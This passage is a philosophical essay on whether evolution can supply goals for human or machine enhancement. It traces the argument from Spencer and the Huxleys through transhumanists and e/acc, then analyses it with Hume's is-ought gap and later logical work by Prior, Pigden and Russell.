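# Evolutionary ethics and the is-ought problem: can evolution supply the goals of human or machine enhancement?

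## What would it mean for evolution to set our goals?

Evolutionary ethics is the attempt to explain morality by evolution, or to draw moral standards from it. People began looking for such standards almost as soon as Charles Darwin applied his theory to humans. Klenk, in *Evolutionary Ethics*, quotes Frederick Pollock, who studied at Cambridge when enthusiasm for the idea was at its height. Pollock and his friends expected natural selection to solve every riddle and meant "to take an active and conscious part in making ourselves fitter".

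A more recent version comes from some transhumanists, who think that people should use technology to go beyond present human limits, and from some people who build artificial intelligence. They say that evolution has produced ever greater intelligence, from the first animals with nerves to apes and human beings, and that we therefore ought to produce more of it, either by improving our own minds or by building machines with better ones.

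The AI researcher Marvin Minsky came close to this argument in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994). He predicted that people would eventually replace every part of the body and brain. He ended by writing that we owe our minds to all the creatures that lived and died in the struggle of evolution, and that it is "our job" to see that their work "shall not end up in meaningless waste". *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022), by the founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement for faster technological development, more directly proposes following the "will of the universe" towards "greater and smarter civilizations".

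### Natural selection, fitness and enhancement

Evolution is change in the heritable traits of a population over time, and natural selection is one of the processes behind it. Members of a species differ, partly because of mutations, which are random errors in the copying of genes. If an inherited difference affects how many surviving offspring its carriers leave, it becomes more or less common in the next generation. Most mutations are harmful or make no difference, and only a minute proportion help, according to *The evolution of personality disorders* (2023). Klenk compares natural selection to dog breeding. A breeder who lets only docile dogs mate will have more docile dogs after some generations. In nature there is no breeder, but some animals leave more young than others in the conditions they live in.

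The peppered moth is a textbook case of natural selection. It has a pale form and a dark form, and birds eat the moths they can see resting on bark by day. During the industrial revolution, soot blackened the bark and the dark form became common. Since 1970, as soot has declined, the change has rapidly reversed. Cook, Grant and colleagues (2012), in *Selective bird predation on the peppered moth*, reported Michael Majerus's last experiment, which he had undertaken to answer critics of the bird predation explanation. The results supported that explanation.

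A small reproductive advantage can make a rare form common. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dark moths leave 1.1 surviving offspring for every one that pale moths leave, and that offspring resemble their parents. The ratio of dark to pale moths then grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, or about 117 (1.1⁵⁰) over fifty generations. A dark form that began as one moth in a hundred would by then make up just over half the population.

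Biologists call the advantage in this example a difference in fitness. Fitness is the expected reproductive success of an organism or type of organism in a given environment. If lightning kills one of two identical twins before it can breed, the twins still had the same fitness, because fitness depends on expected reproduction, not actual reproduction. The term misleads outsiders because "fit" ordinarily means strong or healthy. *Evaluating the Adaptive Fitness of Circadian Clocks and their Evolution* (2024) retells a fable about this that the biologist Michael Menaker told an introductory class. A mighty lion dominates his pride and lives to old age, but he is sterile, so his fitness is zero. A feeble lion mates in secret and dies young, but he passes on his genes.

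Living things also can't all be ranked on a single scale of fitness. The dark moth is fitter than the pale one on sooty bark but less fit on clean bark. Even the right way to measure fitness varies. *Values in evolutionary biology* (2022) quotes Alex Rosenberg and Daniel McShea, who note that the fittest are sometimes those that have fewer offspring in a harsh season and more in a lush one. A trait that helps an organism reproduce may also not benefit the organism itself. Minsky mentions an octopus that stops eating after it spawns, and starves. Removing a certain gland makes it keep eating and live twice as long. He explains that natural selection does not usually favour genes that prolong life beyond what adults need to care for their young.

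When people say that evolution "wants" organisms to reproduce, as they often do, they are using a figure of speech. Darwin had to defend a similar one, "natural selection". Some critics objected that "selection" implies conscious choice, and that plants have no will. Others complained that he wrote of natural selection as an active power or a deity. In a passage added to *On the Origin of Species* in 1861 (available with its later variants on Darwin Online), he conceded that the term was a misnomer if taken literally. But he pointed out that chemists spoke of the "elective affinities" of the elements, although an acid does not literally choose a base, and that nobody objected when a writer said that gravity rules the planets. By Nature he meant "only the aggregate action and product of many natural laws".

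Speaking of evolution as if it had goals does little harm in biology, since anyone can restate the claim in terms of births and deaths. In an argument about what to do, it can lead a writer to assume the conclusion. The founders of e/acc write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy available to do work), and explain that they mean probability. Later in the same text, they call this bias a "will" that people can follow. But people have no duty to bring about an outcome just because it is probable, as a six is on a loaded die.

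Enhancement means changing a human being or a machine so that it can do more than is normal for it now. Bifocals restore something an ageing eye has lost, so they do not count. Connecting new devices to the brain through millions of electrodes, as Minsky imagined, would count because the aim is to provide abilities that biology never has. Bardziński (2014), in *Transhumanism and Evolution*, quotes a more demanding standard from the philosopher Nick Bostrom: a "posthuman" capacity must greatly exceed anything a present-day human could attain.

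Neither standard involves having offspring. A treatment that gave people five hundred healthy years but made them sterile would enhance them enormously and reduce their fitness to zero. So a programme of enhancement is different from "making ourselves fitter" in the biological sense.

### Forecast, permission, explanation and mandate

Writers who connect evolution with enhancement make at least four different claims, sometimes within a few lines of one another.

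One is the forecast that self-transformation, or the arrival of superior machines, will happen. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), expected half a century of growing computer power to yield robots that would "eventually reason like humans", and then machines no longer held back by the slow pace of human learning. Such a forecast may be correct and still leave open whether anyone should welcome the outcome. People who expect a flood, for example, build walls to keep it out. Moravec added that humanity would then have produced "a worthy successor", or else transformed itself, depending on one's point of view. But calling the machines "worthy" is a value judgment, and a trend in computer power can't justify it.

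The founders of e/acc hold that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored", but they also ask people to help accelerate the process. If the outcome is certain, it does not need their help. The founders could answer that effort brings it about sooner, but then they would need to give a reason for wanting it sooner.

A weaker claim is that we are permitted to change ourselves because nothing in nature makes it wrong. Bostrom supports this in a remark quoted by Bardziński, saying that the horrors of nature, including our own nature, are so well documented that he is astonished anyone still treats the natural as a guide to what is desirable or right. This is a good reply to someone who thinks enhancement is wrong because it is unnatural, but it gives no reason to enhance anything, since on this view nature does not make it wrong to stay as we are either. A transhumanist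 who dismisses natural limits as morally irrelevant also cannot present a natural trend as an instruction to enhance, since the trend would be just as irrelevant to what we ought to do.

An explanation is a claim about how we came to have our values. William FitzPatrick gives an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* (revised in 2025). Many people believe that they have especially strict obligations to their relatives, and an evolved tendency to favour kin may be part of the reason. Descriptive evolutionary ethics studies the causes of such beliefs, treating moral judgement as a fact about human beings, much like language. Normative evolutionary ethics, which FitzPatrick calls "prescriptive", is the attempt to use evolution to justify or undermine claims about how we ought to live.

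The word "morality" can refer to the moral capacities and judgements people in fact have or to what people ought to do, so it is easy to confuse the two. The question of how morality evolved is about those capacities and judgements. Even a complete history of the human brain would not settle whether morality requires us to make large sacrifices for distant strangers, which is a question for someone deciding what to do.

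FitzPatrick uses two animal cases to show why explaining a behavior does not justify it. Male lions that take over a pride tend to kill cubs that are not their own, and male superb fairy-wrens tend to philander. Both tendencies are probably adaptations, traits that natural selection established because of their effects. If men turned out to have similar tendencies for similar reasons, that would not justify acting on them. Some philosophers go further and hold that evolution shows ethics to be an illusion. Even if they are right, their view does not help anyone who wants evolution to set goals. As Sober (1998) points out in *Evolution and ethics*, one cannot consistently claim both that evolution shows ethics to be an illusion and that it justifies particular norms.

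Only a mandate, the claim that we ought to transform ourselves or build our successors, supplies a goal. Minsky's "job" is a mandate, as is the e/acc proposal to follow the will of the universe. Bardziński also quotes the biologist Julian Huxley, who mixes a mandate with a forecast when he describes humanity's role as "responsibility and destiny".

### The argument in steps

With the four claims apart, the argument about intelligence looks like this:

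1. Evolution has tended to produce ever greater intelligence.
2. Enhancing human minds, or building machines with better ones, would continue that tendency.
3. *Bridge premise, usually unstated:* we ought to continue what evolution has tended to do.
4. Therefore, we ought to enhance human minds or build machines with better ones.

Steps 1 and 2 concern only what is, or would be, the case, while step 4 concerns what we ought to do. Someone could consistently accept both factual steps and still say that there is enough intelligence on Earth already, or that other things matter more. Step 3 rules out that reply. It is a bridge premise, meaning a value claim that links a fact to an "ought", and anyone who accepts all three premises has to accept the conclusion. David Hume and G. E. Moore gave the classic warnings about arguments that omit or disguise such a step.

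Stating the premise does not refute it, and a defender may want to replace it with a better one. Minsky's closing lines suggest that we owe our minds to other creatures and so must not waste what they achieved. This resembles an ordinary moral reason, since people feel bound by what their grandparents gave up for them. But grandparents often had hopes for their descendants, whereas the fish and early mammals in our ancestry had no project that we could complete or betray. Calling their efforts wasted assumes that those efforts had a purpose beyond the animals' own lives, which is the point in dispute. Such a debt would also leave open how we should repay it, since a peaceful civilisation of unenhanced people might do so as well as a civilisation of machines.

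Minsky's other reasons are better. He thought that we die too early, learn too slowly and handle conflicts between individual and global interests badly. None of these reasons depends on evolution having any authority. Much of his essay is about overruling natural selection, which he blames for our short lives, and replacing it with an "unnatural selection" that can use explicit plans.

Another possible bridging premise is that intelligence is good and we ought to produce more of what is good. This is more plausible than step 3, but it makes step 1 unnecessary, because if intelligence is worth having, it is worth having whether or not evolution tends towards it. Some arguments for enhancement don't rely on the evolutionary trend. Bardziński cites the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who holds that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one they expect to have the best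 life. People dispute this principle fiercely, but its goal comes from an idea of a good life, and parents would use biology only to work out how to reach it.

### Where the argument can fail

The bridge premise may be false. A reader of the e/acc text tried to show this with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer. The doctor says it is the "will of the universe" that the disease should kill her and the nutrients in her body pass to younger living things. The story is effective against anyone who thinks that whatever nature does is right. It is less effective against step 3, because the founders of e/acc could say that they support one long-run trend, the growth of intelligence, and that curing the patient serves it. They would then have to explain why that trend deserves our help when so many other natural processes do not. If they answer that intelligence is valuable,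 they have replaced step 3 with the premise that made evolution unnecessary to the argument.

The factual claim may be false too. FitzPatrick notes that Darwinism denies that evolution is directed to an end and gives no meaning to the idea that human beings are "more evolved" than other species. Step 1 could still be true, because a process without a goal can have a direction, as a river does. We need evidence to tell whether evolution has a lasting tendency towards intelligence. Step 2 needs evidence as well, because natural selection works through differences in reproduction, while engineers design a mind to a plan. Minsky himself remarked that we are now evolving "not in the familiar, slow Darwinian way". Engineers might extend the trend in intelligence while ending the process that produced it.

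Finally, the aim may be a bad one. The inhabitants of some possible world might be far cleverer than we are and use their intelligence mainly to torment each other. If that world would be no better than ours, then more intelligence is not always something we ought to produce, and an argument that recommends it without qualification must have a false premise. The same test applies to versions of the argument that replace intelligence with fitness or complexity.

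It makes sense to examine the bridge premise before the history of life, because the argument fails without it, whatever we discover about fossils or genomes. The worth of the aim needs examining however the other two questions are answered, since people who have never heard of evolution could still want to make cleverer children or machines.

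## Who says that evolution calls for self-transformation?

The argument is older than computers and genetic engineering. Herbert Spencer (1879), in *The Data of Ethics*, made one of the earliest detailed attempts to build an ethics on evolution. He defined "conduct" as acts adjusted to ends, and ranked animals by how well they adjusted them. A microscopic infusorian swims about at random until it bumps into food or something eats it. A cuttlefish hunts, hides in a cloud of ink and anchors itself with its arms. An elephant finds food from far off, breaks branches, sprays itself with water and warns the herd. For Spencer, conduct is "more evolved" when it makes more and better adjustments and so yields more life. He measured life by multiplying its length by its "breadth", the amount of activity in it, because an oyster may outlive a cuttlefish while doing far less.

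This scale ranks animals by the fullness of their lives, not by their fitness under natural selection. Spencer noted that cod must spawn a million eggs for two of the young to reach breeding age. If a pair of elephants also raises two calves that go on to breed, both pairs have had equal reproductive success, yet Spencer placed the elephants far above the cod. He extended the ranking to people, putting "higher races" above "lower races" on evidence such as better-prepared food, better clothes and grander houses, which would place a Victorian gentleman near the top.

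Spencer coined the phrase "survival of the fittest" and opposed government interference with competition between people, as Clark University's *Jungle versus Garden* recounts. Yet he argued that conduct falls short of its limit when one creature's success is another's failure, as when a hawk must kill small birds to feed its brood. Conduct could reach that limit only in "permanently peaceful societies", where people achieve their ends without stopping others from achieving theirs. In his view, conduct is higher still if people also help one another.

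### What pleasure does in Spencer's argument

In the book's third chapter, *Good and Bad Conduct*, Spencer took "good" to mean well adapted to an end, as a good knife cuts and a good umbrella keeps off the rain. He then looked at conduct that serves a person's own life, the raising of children and the lives of others, and concluded that what we call good in each case is "the relatively more evolved conduct". Up to this point, he was explaining how people use the word.

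Spencer saw that calling conduct good because it sustains life assumes that life is worth sustaining, and he asked outright whether evolution had been a mistake. If living brings more misery than happiness, then conduct that prolongs life deserves blame. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether life is worth living, but he thought both judged it by whether pleasure outweighs pain. To support this test, he imagined a world in which having one's pocket picked caused joy and brightened one's prospects, and he said nobody there would count theft as a crime.

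So the bridge premise in Spencer's ethics is about pleasure. More evolved conduct yields more life, life on the whole brings more pleasure than pain, and we ought to aim at a surplus of pleasure. Together these claims do amount to a mandate, and anyone who repeats G. E. Moore's later complaint that Spencer confused "more evolved" with "better" has to account for them. But the second claim is weaker than the argument needs. Even if life is pleasant on balance, a longer and busier life might not be more pleasant, since a creature with more projects and attachments also has more ways to be miserable. To use evolution as a guide, Spencer would have to show that each step up his scale adds more pleasure than pain, and even then evolution would only be evidence of what brings pleasure.

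### T. H. Huxley's reply

The biologist T. H. Huxley, Darwin's best-known public defender, took the opposite side in his 1893 Oxford lecture "Evolution and Ethics". He agreed that our moral feelings had evolved, but argued that our immoral feelings had evolved too, so the thief and the murderer follow nature as much as the philanthropist does. Evolution might explain how we came to have both, he thought, but it could not give us any better reason than we already had for preferring the good ones.

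He blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best", although the organisms that best suit their conditions need not be morally better. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, he said, the fittest might be lichens and microscopic algae, and if it grew hotter, the Thames valley might suit only the creatures of a tropical jungle.

Huxley called the natural course of things, including the struggle for existence, the "cosmic process". He argued that social progress means checking this process at every step and replacing it with an ethical one, which aims to make as many people as possible fit to survive. Being good requires self-restraint, whereas the struggle rewards self-assertion. He concluded that a society makes moral progress by combating the cosmic process, not by imitating it or running away from it. In *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*, published that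 August, the critic Leslie Stephen called this "not a cheerful prospect" and feared that humanity might lose such a fight.

Huxley had also spent thirty years insisting that human beings are wholly a product of nature, which makes it hard to see how they can fight it. He answered this objection in the "Prolegomena", an introduction that he added in 1894. His example was a garden near his house, made a few years earlier by walling off a patch of the Sussex downs and clearing the native plants. The gardener is as natural as the weeds, but if he stopped work, the weeds would choke his flowers and the walls would fall down. If it is illogical for one part of nature to oppose another, Huxley wrote, "I am sorry for logic", because such opposition plainly happens. A bridge is another example, since it is a product of nature, as its engineers are, and yet every breeze strains it.

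That answers the charge of contradiction, but "combat" is too sweeping a rule. Parents' love for their children also evolved, and nobody thinks that morality requires us to combat it. Huxley admitted in a note to the lecture that the ethical process is, strictly speaking, part of evolution, just as the governor that regulates a steam engine is part of the engine. His stronger point would hold even if evolution and morality never conflicted. If natural selection had favoured nothing but kindness, we would still need some other reason to call kindness good.

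Huxley's gardener improves plants without any struggle for existence, by keeping the varieties that come closest to "an ideal of utility or beauty" and discarding the rest. Breeders turned wild kale into cabbage this way, and a small wild pansy into prize blooms. They relied on biological inheritance and variation, but took their ideal from what people wanted to eat or look at. Huxley thought that much might also be done "to change the nature of man himself", since people had already turned a close relative of the wolf into a sheepdog. He explained in a note that he was thinking of how far training alters our natural tendencies. He thus favoured a kind of self-transformation on moral grounds, and expected evolution to hinder it.

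Some listeners thought Huxley had changed sides. Andrew Seth, in *Man's Place in the Cosmos*, wrote that the conclusion had the air of "something like a palinode", or recantation, coming from the prophet of evolution, and Spencer published a criticism of his own. But Huxley's published disagreement with Spencer dated from an 1871 essay. Both men admired peace and mutual help, and they largely agreed about what a good society looks like. They disagreed about whether evolution leads there, and about whether happiness is the final test, because Huxley denied that escaping pain is the proper object of life. Since they read the same biology in opposite ways but arrived at such similar social ideals, they probably did not get those ideals from the biology.

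### Julian Huxley and the business of evolution

Julian Huxley, a biologist like his grandfather T. H. Huxley, did more than anyone else to link evolution with the idea of self-transformation. He helped found the modern theory that combines natural selection with genetics, and became the first head of UNESCO. Ingrid Dunér (2025), in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism*, traces his transhumanism to private notes he made in 1917.

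Huxley knew the case against progress. The zoologist E. Ray Lankester had argued in 1880 that animals tend to degenerate when food and safety come too easily, and Huxley observed in his notes that many biological writers denied progress altogether. Dunér thinks Huxley wanted to believe in progress, but that his grasp of natural selection made this increasingly hard. Huxley resolved the difficulty by defining progress as an increase in an organism's control over its environment and its independence from it. Warm-blooded animals have made progress in this sense. The idea came partly from Nietzsche's Zarathustra, who boasts that accidents can no longer happen to him.

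Huxley drew the result as a graph of progress over time. The curve rises gently to a "critical point", where mind comes to matter more for survival than bodily organisation does, and then climbs steeply. Human beings appear at about the bend. He expected his fellow experimentalists to find the drawing unscientific, which would have been a fair objection, because the shape of the curve depends on how progress is measured. Huxley counted it as a biological advantage that a man's mind can understand a steam engine and a cow's cannot, but the cow would rank higher if the measure were the ability to live on grass. Dunér also cites the biologist Francisco Ayala, who objected that organisms interact with their environments but do not control them. In a footnote, she raises beavers as a possible counterexample.

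If the yardstick is fair, the graph describes the past, and extending the line gives a forecast. Huxley wanted more from it. He no longer believed in God but thought that people could not live sanely without something like a religion, and he hoped that evolution could supply an authority higher than the individual. His brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, warned him in 1942 that a religion devoted to a better future could easily become ruthless in pursuing it.

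On 11 February 1951, Julian wrote himself a note proposing "Transhumanism" as a name for the religion of the future. He had seen the word "transhumanised" in T. S. Eliot's play *The Cocktail Party*. He explained that "trans-" implied transformation and could replace "evolutionary", which made people think of the past. He first used the name in public that April, in a lecture in Washington. Dunér corrects the many histories that give the date as 1927 or 1957, but she also finds that other people had used the word earlier, including the French engineer Jean Coutrot in 1937.

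Julian Huxley's 1957 essay *Transhumanism* made that name known. Huxley wrote that it is as if man had suddenly become "managing director of the biggest business of all, the business of evolution". In his account, no one asked man whether he wanted the post, and he cannot refuse it, because whatever he does will affect the future of life on Earth. Huxley called this man's "inescapable destiny", and he thought we have a "cosmic duty" to realise human possibilities as fully as we can.

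Part of this is true. Human beings affect which species survive and in what conditions, and they would go on doing so even if they decided to do nothing. People with that much influence are responsible for how they use it. But a managing director normally gets instructions from the owners about what the firm is for, and evolution has no owners. We can't infer which direction evolution should take from the fact that we influence it. A government that set aside half the planet for wildlife and left human nature alone would be directing evolution just as surely as one that bred cleverer people.

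Huxley's phrase about realising possibilities does not settle which ones to realise, because torture and tyranny are human possibilities too. He had to choose among them, and he did so by appealing to things people already care about. He wrote that beauty is indispensable and ugly towns are therefore immoral, that understanding and enjoyment are ends in themselves, and that the deepest satisfaction comes from a rich inner life. He also wanted "quality of people, not mere quantity", which sounds more sinister given his support for eugenics. We can argue about every item on this list without mentioning evolution.

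He therefore made three of the four claims distinguished earlier, and used the word "destiny" for two of them. He forecast that humans will shape evolution whether they like it or not. He said that humanity "can, if it wishes, transcend itself", which is a permission, or at least an opening. He also said that humanity has a duty to do so, which is a mandate, and his reasons for it are mostly about human flourishing.

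Huxley's friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, offered a different kind of mandate. Dunér finds versions of the word "trans-humaine" in Teilhard's writings from the late 1930s. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, published in 1955 after his death, Teilhard described evolution as a joint growth of complexity and consciousness. In his account, human beings spread a layer of thought, which he called the noosphere, around the Earth. He expected its many minds to converge on an Omega Point, a final unity that he identified with Christ.

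Teilhard believed that evolution had a destination, while Huxley saw a range of possibilities without any fixed end. Teilhard's theology also gave him a bridge premise that Huxley lacked. If God is drawing the universe towards a union with himself, and we ought to want what God wants, then we have a reason to help evolution along. This reason depends on the theology, so a reader who does not believe in Omega can accept everything Teilhard wrote about the growth of nervous systems without accepting any obligation to advance it.

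### More, Young and Kurzweil

Later transhumanists mostly dropped the idea of founding a religion, but many kept the language of evolution. The Lutheran theologian Ted Peters (2019), in *The Ebullient Transhumanist and the Sober Theologian*, quotes three of them, and each makes a different claim.

Max More, the philosopher behind the "extropian" branch of the movement, defines transhumanism as seeking "the continuation and acceleration of the evolution of intelligent life" beyond its human form. This sounds like a mandate, but More's account of human nature only permits us to change it. He says that human nature is one point on an evolutionary pathway, that it has no claim on our allegiance, and that we can learn to reshape it "in ways we deem desirable and valuable". If our nature has already changed many times, its present form is not sacred. More leaves the direction of further change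 to our values rather than to evolution, so someone who deemed patience more valuable than intelligence could still follow his advice.

Simon Young's *Designer Evolution* (2006) makes a plainer claim, that furthering human evolution through biotechnology is "not only possible, but inevitable". This is a forecast, and like the e/acc forecast, it gives no one a reason to help bring about what it predicts. It is also a bold forecast, since a war, a worldwide ban or a run of failed treatments could prove it wrong.

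The inventor Ray Kurzweil comes closest to the full argument. He divides the history of the universe into six epochs, which run from physics and chemistry through DNA, brains and technology to a merger of human and machine intelligence, and finally to the spread of intelligence through the cosmos. He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, and has long predicted that the decisive threshold, the Singularity, will come in about 2045. In a passage from his 2005 book that Peters quotes, Kurzweil writes that the purpose of the universe "reflects the same purpose as our lives", which is to move towards greater intelligence and knowledge.

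This sentence can be read in two ways. It may mean that our lives already have this purpose and the universe happens to share it. In that case we could pursue intelligence even in a universe with no purpose, and the cosmic history adds encouragement but no reason. Or it may mean that our lives have this purpose because the universe does. Kurzweil then needs to show both that the universe has purposes and that we should adopt them. The epochs can't show either, because they are a list of things that have happened or that he expects to happen. A different author could arrange the same events to lead up to something else, such as the growing power of weapons, which would make a fairly smooth series.

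His forecasts have to be judged on their own evidence. Some look much better now than they did in 2005, but that doesn't affect the argument about purpose.

### Peters's charge and Blackford's replies

Peters thinks that transhumanism rests on a mistake. Transhumanists, he says, ground their optimism on a "doctrine of progress embedded in evolution". They conflate biological evolution with technological progress, suppose that both have a built-in purpose, or telos, and identify that purpose as increased intelligence. The future they hope for then seems guaranteed. Peters objects partly because he ranks love above intelligence and thinks that human sin will turn any technology towards harm. Still, Peters (2020) describes himself as "a transhumanist sympathizer" and applauds the effort to build a better future.

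Peters had made much the same charge in an article of June 2008, and the Australian philosopher Russell Blackford answered that version twice. In a short reply published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Blackford complained that Peters had confused transhumanism with ideas that are controversial within it, such as inevitable evolutionary progress. He developed the point in *H+: Trite Truths About Technology*, published on the Metanexus website. There he wrote that the essential idea of transhumanism is that it is desirable, within limits, to use technology to enhance human capacities. That idea doesn't require evolution to have a direction, so Kurzweil and Young speak only for themselves on this point.

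Blackford's account of evolution is close to T. H. Huxley's. He wrote that the process "simply is". In his view it contains no values, and he sees no reason to think that organisms that appear later are better. He agrees that any transhumanists who believe otherwise are open to criticism. He replaces an evolutionary mandate with values that we endorse after reflection.

Peters argued that every transhumanist needs a doctrine of progress. Christians, he said, can hope for a future that God brings about from outside history, but transhumanists expect the future to grow out of the present by natural causes, so they need the doctrine to be confident that it will be good. Blackford replied that someone can believe that the future has natural causes and still worry that it will be dreadful. This seems right, and it is how most people think about the climate. Only a transhumanist who is *certain*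 of a good outcome needs the doctrine, and Blackford pointed out that many transhumanists work hard to study what could go wrong. His example was Nick Bostrom's work on the risk of human extinction.

Blackford therefore has the stronger case on how widely the charge applies. Peters cites a few prominent authors, and his evidence does not show that all of them made the error. Blackford doubted in a footnote that Young had made it, and the sentence Peters quotes from Young in 2019 supports that doubt, because one can think that people are bound to use biotechnology without thinking that nature intends it. The charge does hold against Kurzweil, since "the purpose of the universe" is hard to read any other way. Blackford replied by disowning that view on the movement's behalf rather than defending it.

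### How many transhumanists need evolution?

Neither man says how many transhumanists hold the premise, and the quotations can't establish the number. They do show that a transhumanist doesn't need it. Bostrom's definition of transhumanism, which Peters quotes, concerns the study of technologies that might threaten civilisation or help us overcome human limitations, and does not mention evolution. Bostrom's remark about the horrors of nature, discussed earlier as a defence of permission, would be hard to reconcile with a belief that nature's tendencies deserve our support. Verdoux, another contributor to the debate, argued in *Rational Capitulationism* (IEET, 2009) that one can consistently deny that technology has steadily improved human life and still hold that we ought to create more advanced posthumans.

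Others find the idea harder to give up. Hughes (2010), in *Belief in Progress vs. Rational Uncertainty*, wrote as a sympathetic insider that transhumanists are torn between an Enlightenment faith in inevitable progress and a rational awareness that humanity may have no future. Dunér includes the continued evolution of intelligent life among the things transhumanists in general seek. So the vocabulary is common, perhaps nearly universal. But an author can talk about "the next stage of evolution" out of habit, or because it sounds grand, and have ordinary reasons for wanting to reach it.

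One way to tell how much these arguments depend on evolution is to remove the sentences about it. Julian Huxley's essay would lose its image of humanity as evolution's managing director but keep its case for education, beauty and a fuller inner life. Max More could still argue that we may change ourselves, and could still appeal to our values. Even Kurzweil would keep his hope that new technology will end hunger and poverty and let people live as long as they like. But he would lose his reason for filling the universe with intelligence whether or not anyone is better off for it.

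## Can facts about evolution tell us what we ought to do?

Critics often accuse evolutionary ethics of "the naturalistic fallacy", a name used for two different objections. David Hume's is that premises that only say what is the case do not entail a conclusion about what we ought to do. G. E. Moore, who coined the phrase, objected to defining "good" as "more evolved" or as any other natural property. PhilPapers' *The naturalistic fallacy* lists both uses, along with a third, about whether goodness could be the same property as some natural one. An argument can make Hume's mistake without making Moore's, or the reverse, so a reply to Hume may not answer Moore.

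### Hume on "is" and "ought"

In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume described a pattern he had found in every moral system he had met. The author begins with statements about what is or is not so, proving that God exists or observing human affairs. Then, without warning, every sentence contains an "ought" or an "ought not". Hume called this change "imperceptible" but "of the last consequence", meaning of the greatest importance. Since "ought" expresses a new relation, he wanted authors to explain how it could be "a deduction from others, which are entirely different from it".

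The remark closes a long argument that reason alone cannot discover right and wrong. One of Hume's examples is a sapling that grows from an oak's acorn until it overtops and kills the parent tree. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderer to the parent he kills, since each destroys what produced it. Yet nobody blames the sapling, so Hume concluded that the wrongness of parricide cannot lie in that relation. A species that drives its own ancestor to extinction is like the sapling, and a biologist could describe the extinction correctly without settling whether it was good.

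In the next section of the *Treatise*, Hume made a related point about the word "natural". If it means the opposite of miraculous, vice is as natural as virtue. If it means usual, heroic virtue is as unnatural as the worst brutality, because both are rare.

The philosopher Charles Pigden argues in *Hume on Is and Ought* that in the famous passage Hume meant only to deny that logic alone can take us from "is" to "ought". Hume did not say that all moral judgements are false or that facts have no bearing on them, and on Pigden's reading he left open whether facts can entail moral conclusions with the help of definitions. For example, "Fritz is a bachelor, so Fritz has no wife" is not valid by logic alone, because "Obama is a Democrat, so Obama has no trousers" has the same form. It becomes valid once we add that no bachelor has a wife, which is true by definition. Hume himself wrote that to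 call an action vicious is to say that you feel blame when you contemplate it. If that definition were correct, facts about our feelings would entail moral conclusions. Pigden thinks the definitions that Hume would need are false.

### Testing the rule with logic

The New Zealand logician Arthur Prior showed in 1960 that the usual version of Hume's rule is false. Pigden (2025) gives one of Prior's examples in *Barriers to Entailment*, a review of the logician Gillian Russell's book of the same name. The example argues, "Tea-drinking is common in England, therefore either tea-drinking is common in England ..." The inference is valid, since a true sentence stays true when we add "or" and anything we like. If the either-or sentence counts as moral, a moral conclusion has followed from a fact about tea. If it counts as non-moral, we can combine it with another non-moral premise, that tea-drinking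 is *not* common in England, and the two entail the moral conclusion that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

The same kind of inference works with evolution. If animals have become more intelligent, it follows that either animals have become more intelligent or we ought to build our successors. But this gives nobody a reason to build anything. To derive the duty from the either-or sentence, we would have to deny that animals have become more intelligent, which was our only reason for accepting the sentence. So Prior's example doesn't undermine Hume's rule in practice, but anyone who relies on the rule has to state it more carefully.

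Pigden's own repair, published in 1989, starts from the observation that the moral words in the tea argument don't affect its validity. If we replace "all New Zealanders ought to be shot" with "all New Zealanders are hedgehogs", the inference is still valid. Pigden proved that whenever a non-logical word appears in the conclusion of a valid argument but not in its premises, we can swap it for any other word of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. So we can't derive a substantive "ought" from premises without one, for the same reason that we can't derive a substantive conclusion about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them.

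This works only if "ought" is an ordinary word like "hedgehog" and not a logical word like "all" or "not". Many logicians treat it as a logical word, which allows harder cases than Prior's. One, from George Mavrodes, relies on the principle that we ought to do only what we can do. If our biology made it strictly impossible for anyone to love strangers as much as their own children, it would follow that nobody has a duty to do so. This inference draws a conclusion about duty from a premise about biology, and it would fail if we replaced the moral word with an unrelated one.

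In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell handles such cases using possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have gone. Some of these worlds count as ideal. "People ought to keep their promises" is true if people keep their promises in every ideal world. Russell calls a sentence normative if we could turn it from true to false by changing *only* which worlds count as ideal. "Tea-drinking is common in England" is not normative, because changing which worlds count as ideal doesn't change how much tea the English drink.

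Russell then proves that non-normative premises can entail a normative conclusion only if, whenever the premises are true, the conclusion stays true whichever worlds we count as ideal. Suppose this condition fails. Then in some case the premises are true and a different choice of ideal worlds makes the conclusion false. The premises remain true under that choice because they are not normative. They can therefore be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid.

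Prior's either-or conclusion falls under the exception, since the fact about tea makes it true whatever our ideals are. His second argument is not a counterexample, because its two premises taken together are normative. Mavrodes's case also falls under the exception, because if no possible world contains people who love everyone equally, no ideal world does.

Nothing similar helps the argument from increasing intelligence. Its premises are that animals have become more intelligent and that building cleverer machines would continue the trend, and its conclusion is that we ought to build them. The conclusion is true if people build the machines in every ideal world, but false if the only ideal worlds are those in which people leave intelligence as it is. The premises can be true in both cases, because which worlds count as ideal does not affect the history of life or whether the machines would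 continue the trend. The premises therefore do not entail the conclusion.

In Russell's logic, anything that happens in every possible world also happens in every ideal one, so it counts as something that ought to happen. If superior machines were inevitable in this sense, it would oddly follow that they ought to exist. But they would also exist in every dreadful world, and nobody could do anything to help or prevent their arrival, so this kind of "ought" can't guide a choice. The forecasters' evidence is also only that such machines will come in the actual world, which is a much weaker claim than that they exist in every possible world.

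These proofs do not show that moral claims are matters of taste, or that they are neither true nor false. Russell's theorem also covers several other barriers. For example, premises about the past do not entail anything substantive about the future, and premises about particular things do not entail that all things are a certain way. As Pigden points out, nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about the future. The barrier between past and future also affects the evolutionary argument. Even if intelligence has increased for five hundred million years, the conclusion that it will keep increasing requires a further premise.

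### Searle's promise

The American philosopher John Searle (1964), in *How to Derive "Ought" from "Is"*, tried to cross the gap openly, without any logical trick. He used five steps:

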